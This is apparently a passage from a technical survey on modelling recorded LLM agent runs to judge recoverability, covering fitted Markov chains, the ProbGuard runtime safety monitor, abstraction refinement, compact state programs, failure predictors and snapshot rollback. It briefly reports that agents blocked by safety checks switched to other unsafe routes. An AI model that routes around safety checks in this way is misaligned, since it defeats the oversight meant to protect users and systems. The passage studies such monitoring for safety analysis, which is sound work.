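The graph can show signs of a bad key. If the environment is deterministic, the same action from the same state should always lead to the same next state. If two arrows for the same action go from one node to different nodes, this suggests that the key has either merged different states into the first node or split a single next state into several nodes.

Feng and colleagues' published graph of three ALFWorld runs contains both errors. The task was to clean a kettle and put it on a shelf. From the first countertop, going to the fridge leads to a closed fridge in one case and an open fridge in another. The key includes what the agent sees and carries but not whether it opened the fridge earlier, so it merges two different kitchen states. This violates the condition for sound merging but does no harm here, because the kettle was on the other countertop. Omitting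 the same kind of information about a backup would produce the false recovery at s2.

The graph over-splits the open fridge into two nodes. An agent that has just opened it reads "You open the fridge 1", while one that finds it already open reads "You arrive at fridge 1". The fridge's contents are the same in both cases, and the agent carries nothing. Along the listed arrows, success is eight actions from the first node and six from the second. An agent at the first node could also have walked straight to the kettle, but no recorded run did so.

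This check can find a wrong merge only if the recordings show the same action taken from both merged states with different results. If the agent in run A had tried to restore the deleted backup, the columns-only graph would contain two restore commands from the same node with different results, and the analyst would know that something was missing from the key. If the agent never tried, the false path would remain and the graph would contain no evidence against it. The analyst should therefore use the recordings to check any path that a verdict depends on, comparing the full states at each point where the path passes from one run to another.

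## Fitting a small Markov chain to recorded runs

A graph of merged states shows whether a recorded path leads to success, but not how likely the agent is to follow it. To estimate that likelihood, an analyst can fit a Markov chain by assigning every moment of every recorded run to one of a few states and counting how often each state follows another. The analyst then computes the reachability probability from these counts. With so few states, many runs pass through each one, so a few hundred recordings may be enough for usable estimates.

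### Predicates and counted transitions

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses such a chain to predict whether an agent will break a safety rule. In one example, a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen longer than a set time while the stove is on. An expert first chooses predicates, which are yes/no questions about the situation. Here the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. The answers at any moment form a vector such as (yes, no, no), and each possible vector is a state. Three predicates allow at most eight states, and each further predicate doubles that maximum.

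The next step is to count transitions. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from the state with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen lead to the state with the stove on, which gives a probability of about 0.17. Some possible transitions may be missing because there were too few runs, so Wang and colleagues use Laplace smoothing, which adds a constant α to every count. Let n(i, j) be the number of recorded transitions from state i to state j, n(i) the number of all transitions out of i, and k(i) the number of next states that the expert allows. The estimate is

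P(j | i) = (n(i, j) + α) / (n(i) + k(i) × α).

Wang and colleagues set α to 1. Transitions the expert has forbidden keep a probability of zero. For example, a car that has collided cannot go on to reach its destination.

The expert therefore has to add irreversibility to the model by hand. In the column example, the expert would have to forbid every transition from s2 (column lost, backup gone) to s0, s1 or the goal. The chain would then give s2 a value of 0, but only because the expert had assumed that the run could not recover from s2.

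Finally, a probabilistic model checker computes the probability that a run will stay safe from each state onward. During a run, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ. The monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. For a recoverability analysis, the model checker can also compute the probability of reaching the goal set G.

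Some rules have deadlines, which the predicates alone do not capture. One traffic rule requires a car to start moving within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. Wang and colleagues run a countdown alongside the chain and treat each combination of predicate values and remaining time as a separate state. An analyst can include an agent's remaining steps in the state in the same way.

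### What the guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that their method is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The analyst chooses a tolerated error ε and a risk δ of exceeding it. With enough runs, the probability computed from the fitted chain is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof first shows that, with enough visits to every state, each estimated transition probability is within ε/B of its true value. When the model checker combines many transitions, these errors grow by a factor of at most B, so the error in the final result is at most B × ε/B = ε.

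B can be very large if the agent tends to stay in the same state. Suppose an agent remains in a state with probability 0.999 at each step, and otherwise succeeds or fails permanently with probability 0.0005 each. Its chance of eventually succeeding is 0.5. If the analyst estimates the per-step probability of success as 0.001 and of failure as 0, the chain predicts certain success. Errors of 0.0005 in the transition probabilities produce an error of 0.5 in the result, which is a thousand times as large.

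For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. In the second test domain, automated driving, B was between 10 million and 100 million, which made the required number of runs impractical. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped smoothing for driving and relied on a weaker guarantee, which covers only the probability that the monitor computes and needs 185 to 1,016 runs. In their experiments, they deliberately used only 30 runs per task or driving scenario, so neither guarantee applies to the chains they tested.

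The guarantee also requires that the runs follow a Markov chain over the chosen states. More data cannot correct a poor choice of predicates. For example, if the predicates omit the backup, s1 and s2 become one state, and more runs only make the analyst more confident in a wrong value.

### How well the warnings worked

The household experiments used an agent based on GPT-4o mini, an older model. The table shows the share of tasks with unsafe behaviour and the share that the agent completed.

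| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline completion rate. It is unclear how much of this improvement depended on accurate probabilities, because reminding the agent of the safety rule at arbitrary moments might also have helped.

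The driving system contained neural networks and handwritten rules but no language model. At θ = 0.3, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation, and the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs. At θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run. Wang and colleagues attribute these false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to errors in the fitted chains. An operator can choose the threshold that works best in tests, but reporting a state's chance of recovery requires an accurate probability.

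Independent evidence is scarce. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. Only one, ProbGuard, used probabilistic model checking. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the nine main claims they assessed across the field.

An intervention also changes the policy, so a chain fitted to the unmonitored agent may not predict what happens afterwards. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, safety checks blocked up to 94% of the agents' unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the rate of safe and correct results stayed below 5%, because the agents switched to other unsafe routes.

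### Clusters of steps as states

TraceToChain, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), finds the states automatically. It describes each recorded step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. It then groups the steps by Ward clustering, which starts with every step as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. It chooses the number of clusters by measuring how much closer the steps are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Typical clusters are "plan", "tool call", "retry" and "reflect".

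These clusters describe what the agent is doing rather than the condition of its environment. In the column example, "tool call" would include steps in s0, s1 and s2, so its value would average over states with very different prospects. To judge recoverability, an analyst would have to add features such as whether a backup exists, and check that the clustering separates states that differ in those features.

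Success and failure are absorbing states, which a run never leaves once it enters them. All other states are transient. If a recording breaks off before the outcome is known, TraceToChain counts its transitions but no final exit. The matrix Q contains the transition probabilities between transient states, and the vector R contains each state's probability of moving directly to success. The reachability probabilities are

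V = N × R, where N = (I − Q)⁻¹

and I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals the infinite sum I + Q + Q² + …, so each entry of N is the expected number of visits to one transient state from another before the run ends, including the starting visit.

For the original column agent, s0 and s1 are transient, and entering s2 counts as failure. From s0, the agent moves to s1 with probability 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.5. From s1, it returns to s0 with probability 0.6. The matrices are

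| From | Q: to s0 | Q: to s1 | R: success | N: visits to s0 | N: visits to s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| s1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.43 |

Only s0 has a direct exit to success, so V(s0) = 1.43 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71 and V(s1) = 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43, the same values as before. Stopping the sum after d terms gives the probability of success within d actions. From s0, that probability is 0.5 within one or two actions and 0.65 within three.

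### Testing the fitted chain

TraceToChain accepts a fitted chain only if it passes two tests. The first compares it with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the current state and the one before it. A second-order chain always fits the recorded data at least as well because it has more parameters, so the test uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each additional parameter. With ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ as the log-likelihoods of the two chains and k₁ and k₂ as their numbers of free parameters,

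ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁).

A positive result favours the first-order chain.

Passing this test is weak evidence when there is little data. With five transient states, each row of a first-order chain has seven possible outcomes and six free parameters, so the chain has 30 parameters in total. A second-order chain needs a row for each pair of states, which makes 150 parameters. It is therefore chosen only if its log-likelihood is more than 120 higher. With 30 recorded runs of ten steps each, it would have to make each recorded transition about 1.5 times as probable on average, so the test would miss a weaker dependence on the past. The test also checks only one additional step of memory, so it may miss the effect of a backup deleted 50 steps earlier if the previous state doesn't show that effect.

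The second test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, compares the distribution of step counts in successful runs with the distribution the chain predicts for them. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Because the test includes only successful runs, a chain could pass even if it predicted the wrong overall success rate.

The two tests detect different problems. On 15 sets of runs simulated from a second-order chain, the KS test rejected none of the fitted chains, but the AIC test rejected all of them. On 30 sets from a first-order chain, both tests accepted every fitted chain.

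*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also tests the whole method on seven simulated sets of runs, modelled on agent frameworks such as ReAct and AutoGPT. For each framework, a known Markov chain generated 400 runs with noisy features. TraceToChain fitted a chain to half of them and predicted the share of the other half that would succeed within each number of steps up to 50. The largest error across all frameworks was 0.053, and the median of the frameworks' largest errors was 0.048. With 200 test runs, a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.035, so random variation could account for much of the error.

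Because all the simulated runs came from Markov chains, the result shows only that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists, not that real agents behave like one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves raw runs from SWE-bench (software repair) and τ-bench (tasks that combine conversation and tool use) to later work, because those runs lack stable step-level features.

### What smoothing does to dead ends

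Suppose a chain has three transient states, and the recorded runs leave one of them 20 times, always to failure. Including success and failure, there are five possible next states. TraceToChain smooths all of these transitions with α = 1, so the estimated probability of moving directly to success is

(0 + 1) / (20 + 5) = 1/25 = 0.04,

although no run ever did so. The state also gets a probability of 0.04 of moving to each of the three transient states, including itself, and 0.84 of moving to failure.

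The estimated chance of recovery is even higher than 0.04, because the invented transitions can lead to success indirectly. Suppose the state is s2, and the other two are s0 and s1 with their usual values of 0.71 and 0.43. Then

V(s2) = 0.04 + 0.04 × (0.71 + 0.43 + V(s2)),

which gives V(s2) ≈ 0.09. An analyst who counts states above 0.05 as recoverable would therefore call s2 recoverable, although nobody can restore the column from there.

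More data reduces the probability that smoothing adds but never removes it. After 1,000 failures, the direct exit to success still has a probability of about 0.001. As long as the smoothing applies to every possible exit, no state in the fitted chain can be a dead end.

Reporting an uncertainty interval does not solve this. In Bayesian terms, the smoothed estimate is the average of a distribution that starts by treating all probabilities for the five outcomes as equally plausible. After 20 failures, the 95% interval for the direct success exit runs from about 0.001 to 0.14. This correctly reflects that 20 failures do not rule out success, but the lower end can never be zero, so the interval cannot express a proof that success is impossible.

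Smoothing the absorbing states as well would be worse. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (2015) smooths every entry of a transition matrix, which suits its purpose of measuring how quickly the starting state stops affecting where a chain is likely to be. The resulting chain is ergodic, so it eventually visits every state from any starting point. If failure were an ordinary state there, the probability of eventually reaching success would be 1 from every state, including failure.

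Smoothing can be sensible for a safety monitor because it keeps the chain from giving an accident zero probability merely because no recorded run had one. In a recoverability analysis, the same constant creates a chance of success even where no recorded run succeeded. Without it, however, a state would get the value 0 even if only one run had visited it and then failed. It therefore makes sense to report the counts next to the estimate, so that readers can distinguish 20 failures out of 20 from one out of one. An exit's probability should be fixed at zero only if there is a separate argument that the exit is impossible.

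### What a good fit does not show

A Markov chain has no actions, so its values describe only the recorded agent. The column agent's chain, for example, contains no information about an agent that always restores the backup.

TraceToChain can estimate what would happen if one of the transition probabilities changed. If the column agent restored the backup with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, V(s0) would rise from 0.71 to 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.91. The analyst has to supply the 0.9, and would have to run the agent again to find out whether a new prompt or a different model would achieve it.

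A chain that predicts overall success well can have badly wrong values for individual states. Suppose every run starts in s0, loses the column on its first action and ends on its second. In half of the runs, the backup still exists and the second action completes the task. In the other half, the first action also destroyed the backup, and the run fails. A chain with only one state for "the column is missing" gives that state the value 0.5.

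This chain predicts the correct success rate and the correct number of steps. A second-order chain would do no better, because the previous state is always s0. The chain passes both of TraceToChain's tests, but the true chance of success is 1 in half of the merged situations and 0 in the other half.

Repeated attempts could reveal the problem. If the agent really had a chance of 0.5 in every merged situation, two independent attempts from the same situation would both succeed 25% of the time, but in this example they would both succeed 50% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that such hidden differences can only raise the probability that all attempts succeed, and recommends comparing the observed rate with the rate expected from independent attempts. The two-history test is a more direct check if the analyst already suspects which situations differ.

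### Refining the states with counterexamples

One can start with a few states and split them when the model gives a wrong answer, instead of choosing all the states in advance. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) does this automatically. A model checker tests a claim on the simplified model. If the claim fails, the checker produces a counterexample, a piece of the model that shows the violation. If the original system can't behave that way, the counterexample is spurious, and the method splits the states responsible for it and tests the claim again.

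Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, adapt this method to MDPs. In a model without probabilities, a single path can show that an unsafe state is reachable. But if the claim is that failure has a probability of at most 0.1, the violation may consist of twenty paths with a probability of 0.01 each. They show that sets of paths, trees and Markov chains cannot represent every violation in an MDP. They therefore use small MDPs as counterexamples, each with a record of how its states correspond to those of the simplified model. Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Finding one from which nothing can be removed takes polynomial time.

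The simplified model keeps the transitions of every state it merges, so if the goal is unreachable in the simplified model, it is also unreachable in the original. However, the simplified model can show a recovery that is impossible in the original, because merging states can create new paths to the goal.

Suppose the column model starts with s1 and s2 merged into one state m, and the claim is that the agent cannot succeed once the backup is gone. Because m inherits the restore action from s1, the model checker finds a path from m to s0 and then to the goal, which violates the claim. In the original model, restoring does nothing in s2, so the counterexample is spurious. The method splits m, and the claim holds in the refined model.

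This procedure needs the original MDP, including the effects of every action in every state, but an analyst of agent runs usually has only recordings. AgentGuard, an earlier system by Koohestani, learned an MDP from recordings but relied on handwritten rules to define its states. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to group similar actions and observations, then learns a model from the runs. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives the states from the recorded variables.

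TriCEGAR records variables at each tool call, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed. From these it builds a decision tree of yes/no questions, and each leaf becomes a state. Each branch uses the question that most reduces uncertainty about which tool the agent will call next, measured by the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of recorded calls that go to each tool.

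TriCEGAR treats the tools as the actions of an MDP and estimates the transition probabilities by counting, without smoothing. A model checker then computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. Unlike a Markov chain, this model can evaluate choices that the recorded agent rarely made. But if the agent used a tool only once and it worked, the estimated probability that it works is 1, and taking the maximum favours such lucky cases.

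A tree trained to predict the next tool can also merge states that differ in whether the agent can still succeed. Suppose the column agent does not notice that the backup is gone, and calls the restore and delete tools in the same proportions in s1 and s2. Checking whether a backup exists then does not help predict the next call, so the tree would not separate the two states, even though only s1 is recoverable. Koohestani and colleagues mention that the tree could instead predict whether a run eventually violates the property under test. With success as the property, this would separate s1 from s2, since some runs succeed from s1 and none from s2. They chose to predict the next tool because that requires no information about outcomes.

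TriCEGAR's planned refinement step treats a counterexample as spurious if the recordings do not support it, which could remove genuine recoveries from the model. In the three column runs from the discussion of hashing, the path from s1 to success joined an action from run B to one from run C, and no single run followed it. If the rule requires one recorded run to match the whole path, it would reject this path and split one of its states. The tree could, for example, separate s0 at the first step from s0 at a later step, which would make s1 look like a dead end. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that a path the recordings do not support may still be possible, and intend the rule only as a guide to where the model needs more detail.

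Koohestani and colleagues' prototype does not yet include the refinement step. They tested the rest on 1,000 ordinary runs of randomised file operations and 1,000 with inserted anomalies, such as extremely long runs or an unusual balance of reading and writing. The prototype detected both kinds of anomaly, but also raised many false alarms about the balance of reading and writing. They suspect that some states are too general, a problem the refinement step is meant to solve.

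## Letting the agent or a program define the states

The agent can define the states itself as it works, so the analyst does not have to choose them by hand. In the State-Centric Decision Process (SDP), Jeong and colleagues propose this approach to supply the four missing inputs. Before each action, the agent commits to a statement about how the world should look afterwards. It then acts and checks the result against the statement. Statements that pass the check become states. ProbGuard also builds its states from true-or-false conditions, but an expert sets them before any run begins.

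### Statements that become states

SDP has four operators, most of which are calls to a language model. The table shows them for the task of renaming the column "phone" to "mobile".

| Operator | Receives | Produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | current state, goal | next statement | "A backup of the table exists" |
| Realize | current state, next statement | action | a backup command |
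| Validate | remaining statements, new output | number of statements in a row that the output confirms | 1, if the output lists the new backup |
| Replan | current state, goal, whole trajectory | new list of statements | a different route to the goal |

The agent first applies Propose repeatedly until it has a complete plan. Here the plan might be "A backup of the table exists", "The column mobile holds all the numbers" and, as the goal, "The column mobile has replaced phone". The agent creates the backup, the output confirms the first statement, and that statement becomes the current state. The agent then runs a command that renames the column and prints the table. If the output confirms both remaining statements, Validate returns 2 and the run is complete. If it confirms neither, Validate returns 0, the state stays the same, and the agent tries another command. After a set number of failed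 attempts, Replan replaces the rest of the plan.

Jeong and colleagues tested SDP on five benchmarks, mostly with the older models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Among the methods that need no additional training, SDP had the best overall result on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Measure | SDP | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (trip itineraries) | itineraries that meet every constraint | 65.6% | 44.4% |
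| AssistantBench (web research) | accuracy | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments in a text game) | average score | 59.2 | 47.9 |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | exact answers | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| MuSiQue (two- to four-step questions) | exact answers | 41.4% | 34.2% |

Some competitors used different language models, so those comparisons are not like for like. In TravelPlanner, handwritten code also removed every option that would break a rule of the official check, so any option the model chose would pass. This filter may account for much of the large gain there.

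A confirmed statement can also be false. Confirmation of the goal agreed with a correct final answer 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue. In AssistantBench, the system accepts any finding with substantive content after two rejections. In ScienceWorld, entering a new room can count as learning where an object is, even if the agent has not seen the object.

Still, the check can catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. The agent that built a website in the wrong directory might have discovered its mistake at step 2 if the check had required evidence for "The working directory is the repository".

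Jeong and colleagues also suggest that success after replanning reflects how recoverable an environment is. ScienceWorld runs that replanned once still reached full success, while success in TravelPlanner fell steadily with each replan. But the TravelPlanner agent can't revise earlier choices when it replans, so it gets stuck if it has picked an expensive flight and can no longer afford a hotel. The task only asks for an itinerary, so another agent could switch to a cheaper flight. The decline may therefore reflect the agent's policy as much as the environment.

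### The Markov claim

Jeong and colleagues prove a Markov property for SDP runs. If s is the latest confirmed statement and s′ the next one, then

P(s′ | s, remaining plan, past) = P(s′ | s, remaining plan).

The proof relies partly on the design of the operators. Realize receives only the current state and the next statement, and Validate receives only the remaining plan and the new output. The proof also assumes that the environment's response to an action depends on the past only through the current statement and the remaining plan, which is much of what it needed to show. A database's response, for example, depends on every earlier command that changed the data, whether or not a statement mentions the change.

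Jeong and colleagues call the assumption mild and argue that it follows from how SDP defines a state. Its states are statements the agent has confirmed, not configurations of the environment with hidden dynamics. But defining states this way does not make the assumption true, because the environment's hidden configuration still affects which statement the agent can confirm next. For example, after running a restore command, the agent can confirm "The column is back" only if the backup exists.

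Replanning causes a further problem, because Replan receives the whole trajectory. Two runs with the same current statement and remaining plan can therefore get different new plans. The proof treats the new plan as the starting point for later steps, but the choice of that plan still depends on the past. In the implementation, Realize also receives a record of failed attempts so the agent does not repeat them. An analyst could add this record to the state, but then few states would recur.

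Jeong and colleagues say they have not applied any downstream method to the resulting states, and claim only that problems such as estimating values are now well-posed. Fitting transition probabilities would still require deciding whether "A backup exists" in one run and "The table is backed up" in another are the same state, which brings back the difficulties of merging states by similarity.

### Damage that no statement mentions

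Suppose the column agent has confirmed "A backup of the table exists", then runs a careless migration and loses the column. The output does not confirm the next statement, so SDP's recorded state stays the same. On its next attempt the agent deletes the backup, and the recorded state still does not change. SDP has now recorded the same state and remaining plan for s0, s1 and s2, although only s2 is a dead end. It also keeps the statement about the backup, which is now false, because Validate compares new output only with statements that are still to come.

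A run can also cause damage while appearing to succeed. If the rename command empties another table that no statement mentions, the output may still confirm every statement, so the run reaches its goal in the model. The agent could have included a statement about that table only if it had thought of the risk beforehand. An agent's own statements are therefore likely to miss errors it does not expect.

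The ScienceWorld version avoids part of this problem because its state also stores the latest observation, the inventory and recent actions.

### Searching for a program that computes the state

Instead of relying on the agent's foresight, one can find out by trial which facts it needs. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, searched for Python programs that replace the agent's history with a short state. After each step, the program φ computes

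new state = φ(old state, last action, new observation),

and the agent reads only the task instruction and this state. For one type of ALFWorld task, putting an object in a given place, the program records the agent's location, the places it has searched, the object it holds and the phase of the task.

An agent that reads only the state behaves the same way after any two histories that lead to the same state, but restricting it this way means it no longer follows the recorded agent's policy.

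The search is a genetic algorithm. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, modifies one program or combines two, and the fixed agent then attempts the training tasks with the new program. The program qualifies if the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as with its full history and reads less text than with the initial program. Otherwise, the language model compares the runs, looks for missing information and revises the program up to three times. Among qualifying programs, the search favours those that produce high success rates and short states.

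Chittepu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of ten types of task. The table shows average success over three evaluations on tasks the search had not used.

| Type of task | Tasks | Success with full history | Success with compact state | Change in input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: place an object | 47 | 99% | 96% | −71% |
| ALFWorld: examine an object in light | 19 | 98% | 100% | −17% |
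| ALFWorld: clean and place | 46 | 70% | 73% | −53% |
| ALFWorld: heat and place | 27 | 78% | 85% | −69% |
| ALFWorld: cool and place | 34 | 75% | 73% | −70% |
| ALFWorld: place two objects | 29 | 92% | 89% | −7% |
| ScienceWorld: lifespan | 12 | 86% | 92% | −48% |
| ScienceWorld: forces | 12 | 64% | 69% | +5% |
| ScienceWorld: classification | 16 | 44% | 46% | −57% |
| ScienceWorld: genetics | 12 | 69% | 86% | −38% |

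Across all 254 tasks, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher with the compact state, but this difference was not detectable statistically (95% interval −1.8 to +5.3). The agent did 10 points worse with a window of recent steps than with a compact state of about the same length, which shows that the choice of information mattered, not just the length.

For two types of task, the search found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps. In one of them, the forces task, a run lasts at most 40 steps, so the state that was meant to be compact contained the entire history.

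Chittepu and colleagues also hid parts of the state from the agent to see which ones it needed. In the cleaning tasks, hiding the record of which objects were already clean reduced the success rate from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. An analyst can use such tests to find out what a state must contain for a particular agent. The results may not hold for other agents, although the ALFWorld programs also worked about as well as the full history when the agent was a Qwen model.

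### Average success and rare states

Like a fitted chain, a program can do well on average and still merge histories with very different chances of success. Suppose 98% of runs rename the column without trouble, 1% lose the column but keep the backup, and 1% lose both. A program that records only "the column is missing" merges the two kinds of loss. If the agent always tries to restore the backup when the column is missing, and this works whenever the backup exists, it succeeds in 99% of runs. It could do no better with its full history, so the average success rate doesn't reveal that the merged state includes both runs that are certain to succeed and runs that cannot.

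If the short state leads the agent to give up whenever the column is missing, its success rate falls only to 98%, well within the tolerance, but the agent fails in every run it could have saved.

The search might never encounter these situations. It used 12 training tasks for each ALFWorld type and ran each task once per program. If 2% of runs lose the column, there is a 78% chance that none of the 12 does. With so few tasks, weak programs can also qualify by luck. If the agent solves all 12 tasks with its full history, a program with a true success rate of 80% qualifies 27% of the time. Testing on new tasks can expose a program that is weak on average, but it provides little evidence about states that almost never occur.

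The search also encourages programs to discard information, because its prompt instructs the language model to remove whatever is no longer useful. For example, the program for placing an object deletes its list of places still to search once the agent sees the target. This makes sense when the run goes well, but after an error the agent may need the deleted information again.

A stricter criterion would require the agent to choose its actions with nearly the same probabilities when given only the state as when given its full history. Chittepu and colleagues prove that this would limit the change in success, but consider it unnecessarily strict because a task can have many successful solutions. A program that meets this criterion could still merge s1 and s2 if the agent has not checked for the backup, as TriCEGAR's decision tree could. Starting the training runs from damaged states would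 probably help in judging recoverability, because rare situations would carry more weight. The analyst could then apply the two-history test to pairs of histories that the program merges.

### Predicting the outcome from the history

To group histories by their chance of success, as in Hutter's bound, the analyst must estimate that chance. One way is to train a neural network to estimate it from the outcomes of past runs. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained such a network, Precog-RM, in *Divergent Paths*. An existing text encoder turns each action and observation into a list of numbers, and a small transformer condenses the whole run into one vector.

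For a new task, Precog-RM needs some completed runs with known outcomes. It averages the vectors of the successful runs and those of the failed runs. If a new run's vector is at distance d₁ from the success average and d₀ from the failure average, the predicted probability of success is

e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₀)).

In each round of training, Gill and colleagues drew four successful and four failed runs of one task as examples and adjusted the network to classify other runs of that task correctly. They used only tasks with both outcomes. If every known run of a task failed, the method has no successful runs to average and can't make a prediction, although a verdict on recoverability might be especially useful for such a task.

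On complete runs of new tasks, Precog-RM had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the benchmark and the agent's model. Gill and colleagues trained another version on shortened runs to predict outcomes before a run ends. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it made early predictions for 45% of customer-service runs, of which 84% were right, and for 37% of function-calling runs, of which 90% were right. In medical diagnosis, its early predictions were near chance. On benchmarks missing from its training data, the network did no better than an untrained one.

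Precog-RM also ignores the order of steps, because including it made predictions worse. But order can determine whether a run can still recover. An agent can restore a column damaged by a careless migration if it backed up the table beforehand, but a backup made afterwards contains only the damaged table. If both runs contain the same commands and output, Precog-RM gives them the same vector.

### Why predicted failure is not a dead end

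Even a perfect predictor would estimate only the original agent's chance of success. From s1, the column agent succeeds with probability 0.43, while the best policy succeeds with probability 1.

Training labels blur the difference further. *PrefixGuard* (2026) presents a warning monitor trained only on final outcomes, which has to learn from runs that can begin the same way and end differently. If every step of a failed run is labelled a failure, the label also covers steps at which success was still likely. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) addresses this by treating a failed run as still valid until its first uncorrected critical error, though that error may have been correctable.

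A predictor can also score well by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that scores each run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but only 0.50 within each task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score.

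In the larger data sets of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, such a predictor reached up to 0.945 across tasks. When they compared runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that read the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early became worthwhile only when a monitor scored about 0.84 to 0.93. Precog-RM's scores already compare runs of the same task, so the objection to cross-task scores does not apply to them.

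The evidence is mixed on how early in a run failure becomes predictable. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of the model's uncertainty separate successful from failed runs mainly near the end. According to *Doomed from the Start* (2026), the model's internal activations predict failure earlier than its visible behaviour does. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested internal activations, but found only a weak early signal within a task.

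Some failures are unpredictable because they depend on chance at the last step. Gill and colleagues took completed medical runs, removed the final diagnosis and had the same model make the diagnosis ten more times. For the three models in their main experiments, 17–34% of runs gave mixed results, with more than 20% but less than 80% of the new diagnoses correct. Many failed runs could therefore have succeeded from the same history. For the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, only 3% of runs gave mixed results. Repeating the rest of a run measures the agent's chance of success directly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this from intermediate steps of failed coding runs.

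## Restoring an earlier state by snapshot or replay

Every model discussed so far replaces the real state with a simpler description, which may omit the fact that decides whether a run can recover. Restoring the state itself avoids this problem. If an analyst restores the database server to its state after step 7, its backups, locks and log files return too, even if nobody thought to list them. The analyst can then let the agent continue from there and see whether it recovers. However, a restored state covers only one moment of one run, and someone must have saved enough information to rebuild it.

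| Way back | What it restores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Load a snapshot | files and, in some systems, the memory of running programs | anything outside the saved area |
| Replay: reset the environment and repeat the recorded actions | whatever the actions produce the second time | chance events, other people's changes, effects that depend on the time |
| Feed back recorded tool results without running the tools | the context | the environment state |

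Suppose the analyst wants to restart the column agent from s1, where a careless migration has lost the column but a backup exists. A snapshot taken in s1 restores that state. A replay runs the careless migration again, and because that migration works half the time, the replay may end at the goal instead. If the replay returns recorded results without running the commands, the agent reads that the column is gone, but there is no damaged database for its next command to repair.

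Recorded results are enough if the analyst only wants to sample the agent's next action. They are also useful alongside the other two methods, because they rebuild the context without having the model regenerate its earlier replies.

### Saving files and memory together

AgentRewind, the recovery system by Zhuang and colleagues, saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. To return to a checkpoint, it reverts changed files in the agent's workspace, restores deleted ones, removes new ones and takes the earlier context from its log. It does not restore running programs or undo network requests.

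Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met, and a run ended after five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. When agents continued from where they were, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 mini 33.7%. AgentRewind raised the success rates of both models and also did better than starting over with notes from earlier attempts. This suggests that returning to an earlier state can help a stuck agent. It doesn't show that the later state was a dead end, because the rewound agent also had a cleaner context and notes on what had gone wrong.

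A running program keeps parts of files in memory, so if only the files are restored, it may act on contents that are no longer on disk. Restoring only the program's memory causes the opposite mismatch, because memory then holds older contents than the disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restores both together.

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only changes. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, the average step changed 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the file system. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty layer on top for new ones. To save the memory, it makes a frozen copy of the running program, which initially shares all its memory with the original. A rollback switches back to the old file layers and starts a new program from the frozen copy.

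| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
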